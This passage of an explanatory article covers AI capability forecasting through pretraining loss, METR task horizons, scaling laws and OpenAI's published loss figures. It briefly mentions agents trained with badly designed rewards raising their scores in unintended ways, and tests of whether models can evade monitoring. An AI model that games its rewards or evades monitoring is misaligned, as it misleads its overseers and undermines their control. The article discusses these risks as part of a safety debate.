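# Forecasting AI capability: pretraining loss, task horizons and the competing trend curves

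## Two measures of AI progress: prediction loss and task length

Forecasting AI capability means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, usually by measuring how they have improved so far and extending the trend. Most of the work concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. For years developers reported scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, but each benchmark is useful only for a short time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows one of them, a broad test of knowledge called MMLU. GPT-2, an early model from the developer OpenAI, scored 32.4%, where random guessing gets 25%. GPT-3 reached 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, scores have little room to rise. Harder tests then replace the old one,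 but nobody can place 45% on the new test and 90% on the old one on a common scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this leaves no scores from which to draw a long trend line.

Two measures get around this, at least in part. One is how well a model predicts text, which is what its developers first train it to do. The other is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Both have records going back several years. The two trends diverged between 2023 and late 2025, and extending one now gives a very different forecast from extending the other.

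### Tokens, pretraining and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The developer has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks.

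The error on a single token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a text reads "she put the kettle on", and the model has seen "she put the kettle". Early in pretraining it gives "on" a probability of 0.5, and the error is −ln(0.5) = 0.693. Later it gives "on" a probability of 0.6, and the error falls to −ln(0.6) = 0.511. A probability of 1 would make the error zero, while a probability of 0.01 would make it 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large errors. The cross-entropy loss, also called the pretraining loss or just the loss, is the average of these errors over a large sample of text that the developer has kept out of training, and a lower loss means better predictions.

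Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among, and in the kettle example it falls from 2 to about 1.67. Because either number can be converted into the other, writers use the two names interchangeably. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

A difference in loss is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. For example, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.511, a difference of 0.182, which is the logarithm of 1.2. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, released loss figures for the company's own models in a blog post, which *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) dates to 22 November 2026. On a sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and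 the newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary, the geometric mean of the probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% to over 45%. These steps look small, but Pachocki regards progress on this number as the main way in which surprising new capabilities arise.

### Agents and task horizons

After pretraining alone, a model only continues text. To get a model to carry out tasks, developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program that gives it tools, such as the ability to run code, and lets it repeatedly act and receive the result.

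Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out to measure very weak and very strong agents on one scale. Most of them worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and used the time a person needs as the measure of a task's difficulty. An agent's task horizon is the length of task, in human time, that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

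One of the shortest tasks in the collection is to pick which of four files, "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" or "run.md", is a shell script. This takes a person with the relevant background three seconds. One of the longest, which takes such a person eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing financial trades by writing custom code for a graphics chip. The target is a thirtyfold speed-up with every existing function kept intact. An agent with a horizon of one hour should nearly always pick the right file and should usually fail at the graphics code.

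METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its measurements, corrects several misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The human times are based on someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who will be slower than a person who has worked on it for years.

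The 50% in a model's 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first published values as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

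### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of two to three hours, depending on the version of the estimate. Using three hours, Lee calculates a ratio of 5,400. This range is too wide to show clearly on a linear scale. If the point for GPT-5 were one metre above the axis, GPT-4, at four minutes, would be about two centimetres above it, and GPT-2 about a fifth of a millimetre.

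Chart-makers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from one minute to two takes up as much height as the step from one hour to two, because both are doublings. A straight line on such a chart rises by the same height every year, so it multiplies the horizon by the same factor every year, and growth by a constant factor is what exponential growth means. In symbols, if the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, then after t days it is

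h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into log h₀ + t/D, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. D is the doubling time. To turn it into a yearly factor, put t = 365:

yearly factor = 2^(365/D)

Kwa and colleagues fitted a task-length doubling time of 207 days to models released between 2019 and early 2025, which implies growth of about 3.4 times a year (2^(365/207)). By November 2026 the press was reporting a doubling time of four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which implies growth of 8 times a year.

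The difference between annual growth factors of 3.4 and 8 compounds quickly. Over three years, a three-hour horizon would grow 39-fold at the slower rate, to about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks. At the faster rate it would grow 512-fold, to more than 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is over the value of D and whether it stays constant.

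### The puzzle

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its loss on the company's code was about 0.91 and its horizon was about four minutes. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, finds little difference in pretraining between the two, going by the graph in Pachocki's post. Yet Lee reports a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, half of the 12 hours that METR then estimated for the leading model. That is 90 times GPT-4's horizon, or six and a half doublings in 33 months. METR's estimates are noisy at this length, but even if GPT-5.2's horizon were only three hours, the growth would be 45-fold. So loss, which developers had used for years to track their own progress, hardly changed while the tasks their agents could finish went from minutes to hours.

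Pretraining loss does not reflect everything developers do to improve a model. OpenAI concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises capability without changing perplexity. Its first model built around such reasoning, o1, came out in December 2024 with a horizon of about 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's. GPT-5 also used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article attributes this to a shortage of chips and to researchers finding cheaper ways to turn computation into performance. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, likewise describes the gains of 2025 as coming largely without bigger training runs.

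Some of the flatness may also come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while prediction improves.

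Comparing the two lines by eye can also mislead because the loss is already a logarithm, so a small drop can represent a large change. A drop of 0.1 per token makes a 100-token passage e^10, or about 22,000, times more probable under the model. This is a reason not to dismiss a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 as trivial, although it is an open question whether anything like that compounding carries over from predicting a passage to finishing a job.

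In 2026 the loss began to fall again, rapidly. thezvi dates the change to GPT-5.3, and OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-running investments in research and compute, and less to automation. Pachocki writes that after the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. This is one company's account of its own models, and the timing does not show that the lower loss caused the results. Meanwhile, the horizon chart had few tasks left that were hard enough for the best agents. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America summarizes the results as continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker performance on tasks that require judgment.

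### Which line to extend

A forecaster who extrapolated OpenAI's loss trend from GPT-4 would have missed that loss would stay flat until late 2025. Even one who foresaw this would have predicted almost no progress from it, although task horizons grew ninetyfold in that period. Extrapolating the growth in horizons can mislead just as easily. If it came mostly from a one-time switch to reasoning models, the forecast will be too high. But the renewed fall in loss may add to the gains from post-training, which would make the forecast too low.

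With a simple extension of their trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that horizons will keep growing. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but Pachocki says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that none of them crosses until they can monitor their models better. Loss is hard to use for forecasting because a predicted loss does not show what a model will be able to do. Horizons are measured in hours of work, which employers would recognise, but a straight line through past releases does not explain why the next model should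 fall on it.

Several steps connect pretraining loss to task horizons. As developers use more computation for pretraining, loss falls regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss, which is an average over tokens, should then lead to higher test scores, though the two measure different things. Test scores must in turn be related to task horizons, but most tests consist of short questions, while a long task requires many actions and an early mistake can spoil the rest. Post-training and extra computation at the time of use can also raise scores and horizons without changing the pretraining loss. The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and draw a line, whose slope depends on how fast developers add computation and improve their methods.

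## How pretraining loss falls, and the loss record OpenAI published

A developer who uses more computation in pretraining gets a lower loss, and can predict roughly how much lower before starting. The idea in its present form goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They trained models of many sizes and plotted the final loss against model size, amount of text and computation. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to straight lines, some of which held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by about 11%. A formula fitted to such a line is called a scaling law.

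### The formula and its constants

Most forecasters now start from the version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's laboratory DeepMind. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the lowest loss any predictor could reach. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training makes the word after "my sister's name is" certain. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. Together these two terms are the reducible loss. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

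Take the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- finite model: 406.4 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.34 = 0.083
- finite data: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163
- loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is roughly 6 × N × D, here 5.9 × 10²³ operations. If the developer uses ten times as much computation and splits the increase evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss comes to about 1.86. The total loss falls by less than 4%, but the reducible part falls by almost 30%, from 0.25 to 0.17.

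Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data points from one of the 2022 paper's graphs and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants did not fit those points well and that the published margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. The new fit gave E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37.

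| Computation (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Reducible part | Loss, 2024 constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 0.25 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.86 | 0.17 | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 | 0.12 | 1.89 | 0.07 |

A simple check supports the newer constants. For a fixed amount of computation, the split between parameters and tokens is best when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because moving a little computation from one to the other then gains nothing. At Chinchilla's size, the 2022 constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that DeepMind should have trained a smaller model on more text. The 2024 constants give about 0.028 for both, so the corrected formula is consistent with the model DeepMind built and with the paper's advice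 to grow parameters and tokens in equal proportion.

The two fits differ by only 0.03 in their predictions of Chinchilla's loss, but their estimates of how much of that loss a developer can still remove differ by more than a third. Even hundreds of training runs therefore leave the loss floor poorly determined, and nobody outside OpenAI has that much data on OpenAI's models.

With either set of constants, each tenfold increase in computation alone lowers the loss by less than the one before. If a developer multiplies its computation by ten every two years and changes nothing else, then with the 2022 constants the loss falls by 0.07 in the first two years, 0.05 in the next two and 0.04 in the two after that. If a developer's loss starts falling faster, its computation has jumped, its methods have improved, or the way the loss is measured has changed.

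### Predicting GPT-4, and where the law stops

OpenAI used a scaling law to predict GPT-4's final loss. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a simpler curve, with loss as a function of computation plus a floor, to small models built in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without looking at partial results, and it was very accurate. The loss was measured on code from the company's internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

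This result is strong but narrow, because the small models shared GPT-4's design and training method. Between model generations, developers change the design and training method as well as the size, which changes the constants in the fitted curve.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much such changes reduce the computation needed for training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known model design and a public dataset, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At the largest size they used, 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data let them reach a given result with 12 times less computation, and the newer designs with 3.7 times less. They warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They add that the main benefit of new designs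 may have been to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models cannot detect.

Patel and Han scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare the models by loss on one fixed text because they were varying the training data, and a model whose training data resembles the test text has an advantage unrelated to its general ability. OpenAI's record does compare models by their loss on one fixed text.

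### What OpenAI published

Companies rarely publish loss figures, because these show competitors how good their pretraining is. OpenAI published some in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki's post of November 2026. It gives the log-perplexity of 13 base models (models that have been pretrained but not post-trained) from GPT-3.5 onward. All 13 were measured on the same text, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of company code.

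Pachocki's prose gives rounded figures for a few of the models, and people at two other companies have supplied more. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It shows Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, beside OpenAI's. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the reply by the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models to three decimal places. Mustafa Suleyman, head of AI at Microsoft, announced that the company had tested its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's text with OpenAI's permission. MAI-2 scored 0.819, which he put in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

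| Model | Year of release | Log-perplexity of the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 0.904 |
| o1 | 2024 | about 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | near 0.82 |
| Model that OpenAI used on open mathematical problems | 2026 | about 0.76 |

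The last named model on the chart is GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unnamed internal model has an even lower loss. These losses can't be meaningfully compared with Chinchilla's much higher 1.94, because they were measured on code, which is more repetitive than general text, and with a different tokenizer.

Loss did not fall steadily through the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than the later o3 and GPT-5.2. It was an unusually large model, and OpenAI did not follow it with another of that size for a while. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 by further training GPT-4o's base model. The chart orders models by release date, so a reused base model appears again further to the right at the same loss. Part of the flat stretch may therefore reflect how often OpenAI trained a new base model, more than how good a base model it could have trained.

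### How far to trust the measurements

OpenAI's change of tokenizer could hide progress in the loss per token. In a hypothetical case, the old tokenizer averages 4 bytes of code per token and the new one 4.4. Dividing the loss by ln 2 and then by the bytes per token gives bits per byte, a measure that does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. A loss of 0.91 with the old tokenizer is 0.328 bits per byte, and a loss of 0.904 with the new one is 0.296. The loss per token has fallen by less than 1%, while the bits per byte have fallen by about 10%.

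If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the loss was less flat from 2023 to 2025 than it looks. The tokenizer is a poor explanation for the 2026 drop, though, unless OpenAI changed it again. Suleyman says Microsoft's model uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's, which makes those two results directly comparable. He suggests that companies report bits per byte in future.

The choice of text is a more serious problem, because it is all code from one company. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the things developers adjust to improve their models. If a company raises this share, its models will predict code better, but they may predict text on other subjects less well. OpenAI says it left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because they saw so little code that their loss on it would be a poor guide to their general ability.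 OpenAI also acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out data here. This matters less for comparisons between models, since all of them are tested on the same passages and an unusually hard one raises all their losses together.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes on AI scaling, has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. If the snapshot is recent, it contains libraries and conventions that did not exist when OpenAI trained the older models, so those models would do worse on it than on code from their own time. And if language models wrote part of the code, newer models trained on similar output should predict it easily.

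Microsoft's result is some evidence against the worst version of this worry, in which OpenAI's own code has leaked into its training data. Microsoft's model reached 0.819 on the same text, far below anything OpenAI had before 2026. This evidence is not conclusive, because Microsoft had access to the test set and its model is as recent as the OpenAI models it matches. A second curve, measured on general prose or on code people wrote before 2022, would be a much better test.

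### The break in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of the figures, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight segments to the points, leaving out the unnamed internal model. The best place for the bend was February 2026. Before it the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after it by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. With time t in years and the break at t₀, where the fitted loss is L₀, the fit is

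L = L₀ − 0.022 × (t − t₀) before the break

L = L₀ − 0.156 × (t − t₀) after it

OpenAI expects its next surprises at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new rate, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the old rate, it would take nearly three years to reach 0.70 and more than three and a half to reach 0.68.

The published losses clearly bend downward after GPT-5.2. They stay between 0.876 and 0.91 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then drop to 0.76 within a year, a fall several times the width of that range. The sevenfold acceleration is much less certain, because it depends on the slope of the first segment, which averages two very different periods. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in at most a little over a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, it fell by only 0.008, or about 0.004 a year. If the first segment started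 at GPT-4, the acceleration would look far greater than sevenfold, but relative to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, there may be hardly any acceleration in 2026. The second segment also covers only about nine months and a handful of models, which is little data for estimating a yearly rate.

Seen this way, 2023 to 2025 is the odd period. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar view and criticises METR's analysis for leaving out the most ordinary explanation. OpenAI, gw argues, had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, as people in the industry widely knew. Around March 2026 it completed a model code-named Spud, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than its earlier pretraining runs had used. Once it had solved the technical problems,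 it could apply the accumulated research and scale up several times in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which is enough time for a very large training run, since outsiders usually estimate that one takes three to four months.

gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to have proved it. It agrees with OpenAI's own account, in which long-term investments in research and computation did most of the work. If it is right, a good part of the 2026 fall is catching up, and the rate should drop once the backlog of ideas and chips is gone.

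Pachocki also says that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks a run of discoveries like the one in mathematics is conceivable in pretraining as soon as 2027. Better models would then find better training methods, which would produce better models. The loss could keep falling quickly even after the backlog was gone. The published points cannot distinguish this from catching up, because both would produce a steep line through 2026 and differ only later.

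Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the same smooth curve as GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, more computation would be enough to explain the fall in loss. Results well below that curve would mean that OpenAI had found better methods or better data. Kaplan's reply gives a little of this information for Anthropic. According to IT之家, he disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, many of them much less. That limit is about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla four years earlier.

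### Loss beside task horizons

Four of the models have both a loss in OpenAI's record and a horizon among the rounded figures Lee takes from METR. The horizon estimates have wide margins of error, especially the longest one.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Fall since the row above | 50% horizon | Growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 0.08 | 4 minutes | 8 times |
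| o1 | about 0.904 | about 0.006 | 40 minutes | 10 times |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about zero | about 6 hours | 9 times |

The horizon grew eight- to tenfold at every step, but only the first step came with a real fall in loss.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are another pair with similar losses. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve the model mainly by making it larger, and it answered without first reasoning at length. GPT-5.5 came out more than a year later as a successor to GPT-5.2, whose task horizon was already around six hours. A forecaster looking only at loss would have rated GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 as equally capable.

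Kaplan makes the same comparison with a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score per model. Anthropic uses its own version of the index internally. IT之家 reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o, 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, whose losses differ by at most 0.002. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same pretraining loss as one another, but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

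The table of horizons cannot show whether a falling loss brings progress on its own, because the loss hardly changes in two of the table's three steps. The 2026 models would be the natural test, but developers also improved their post-training that year, so even a large jump in horizons would not show whether lower loss or better post-training had caused it.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki does not dispute any of this. He argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that everything afterwards, including reasoning, prompting and reinforcement learning, draws them out. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. Prediction and compression are the same problem, because a program that gives the next token a probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to 1.31 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10 bits. To store code in fewer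 bits, a model has to learn the code's regularities, from spelling and syntax to the program's purpose.

OpenAI cites the history of its own models as evidence. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 could already make good use of written-out reasoning, which led the company to train reasoning models. On this account, the long horizons of o1 and its successors were latent in GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI spent the next two years drawing them out. The advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came at losses below 0.8.

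Pachocki also argues that it would make little sense to give most of today's benchmarks to GPT-2, but every generation of models can be tested on predicting the next token, and no model has saturated that test yet. The test also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research, which he considers important if automation is about to change the pace of research.

The history is suggestive, but it shows only that the milestones coincided with falls in loss. Almost everything about these models improved from one generation to the next, so almost any measure of their quality would line up with the same milestones. Nobody used the loss to predict the milestones. Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, replied to the post that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The idea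 that post-training only draws out existing abilities is also difficult to refute, because one can say that whatever a model manages to do after further training was an ability it already had. The claim would be more informative if it included an estimate of how far post-training can take a base model of a given loss, because there was no sign of a limit from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

Pachocki concedes that loss has other weaknesses besides failing to capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on OpenAI's code, which is the E of the scaling law.

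Because the floor is missing, a given fall in loss could represent a modest improvement or an enormous one. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the computation removes 29% of the reducible loss. At that rate, if the floor is at 0.3, a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 cuts the reducible loss from 0.60 to 0.46, which would take about 6 times the computation. If the floor is at 0.65, the same fall cuts the reducible loss from 0.25 to 0.11, which would take about 240 times. These figures are only illustrative, since the true rate for OpenAI's models and code is surely different. Pachocki expects that near the floor, progress in loss will appear to slow while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, a forecaster could not tell from a flattening curve whether pretraining was running out of gains or entering its most productive stretch.

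### Limits tied to loss

Pachocki proposes a series of limits, each of which developers could cross only after reaching an agreed milestone. For the first, the milestone might be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written-out reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he gave no value or date for the first limit. It also reports doubts from researchers at Google DeepMind, who say a low perplexity score does not prove that a model is accurate.

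Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to train models below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points on Anthropic's index.

He has two further objections, according to IT之家. One is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people have a reason to manipulate it. A developer could leave much of its code data out of pretraining and train on it later, which would keep the official loss above the limit. The other is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach an agent to raise its score in unintended ways. Kaplan would combine several safeguards: capability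 scores taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build the next one.

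## From pretraining loss to test scores

To get from a loss forecast to a test score, a forecaster usually adds one step. The scaling law gives the loss that a planned model should reach with its budget of computation. A second curve, of test score against loss, comes from smaller models that already exist, and the forecaster reads off the score at the predicted loss. Researchers call this a downstream scaling law, because a downstream task is any test or job on which they judge a trained model. The usual curve is S-shaped:

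score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from pure guessing, a is the maximum gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. On a four-option test with the made-up values b = 25%, a = 65%, L₀ = 2.0 and k = 10, a model with a loss of 2.2 scores 33%, one with 2.0 scores 57.5% and one with 1.8 scores 82%. In the steep middle part of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. The two published fits of the Chinchilla formula differ by 0.03 on Chinchilla's loss, which would change the score by about 5 points in the middle of this example's curve.

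Better loss forecasts would reduce that error, but they wouldn't improve the curve itself, which assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score. The way a test turns probabilities into marks is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

### How a probability becomes a mark

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through the calculation of test scores. They used twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and five families of open models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. On these benchmarks, the testing program looks up the probability the model gives each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model does not write an answer. For every question, the researchers calculated the rank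 correlation between a model's training computation and its result. A correlation of 1 means that more computation always gave a better result on that question, and 0 means no relation.

The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written next. This is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at this stage. Turning the logarithm back into a probability leaves the order of the models unchanged, so the rank correlations stay the same. The program then discards the probability given to anything except the options on offer and rescales the rest to add up to 1. After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered the correlations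 further. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same ordering in at least 82% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that they checked.

Rescaling does so much damage because it brings in the wrong answers. The loss depends on the probability of the right answer and takes no account of how the model divides the rest. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and four models of increasing size give these probabilities:

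| Model | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Loss on "Canberra" | Canberra's share of the four | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.91 | 50% | right |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 33% | wrong |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 38% | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 67% | right |

The loss improves at every step. From A to B it falls by 1.61, but the answer goes from right to wrong. From B to C it falls by 1.10, and the answer stays wrong. Model A has hardly learned that a city should come next, and picks Canberra by a narrow margin. Model B has learned that the answer is a well-known name in Australia, which helps Sydney more than Canberra. The real models behaved similarly. As computation grew, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for any given probability of the right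 answer, those of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The model is guaranteed to answer correctly only if the right answer's share of the probability is above one half. If that share is 0.4, the model is right if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly and wrong if it puts it all on one rival.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, these shifts in probability from one wrong option to another do not cancel out over a whole test. A shift changes the mark only if one of the two options was close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no matching shift in the other direction to offset it.

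Part of the last drop in correlation, however, comes from tied marks. One of the model families has eight sizes. If only the largest model answers a question correctly, the results are perfectly ordered by size, but the correlation between size and mark is just 0.58 because seven of the eight marks are tied. Right-or-wrong marking therefore looks somewhat less predictable in this analysis than it is. The fall from 90% to 40% happens before any marking, so tied marks can't explain it.

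### The same loss from different training data

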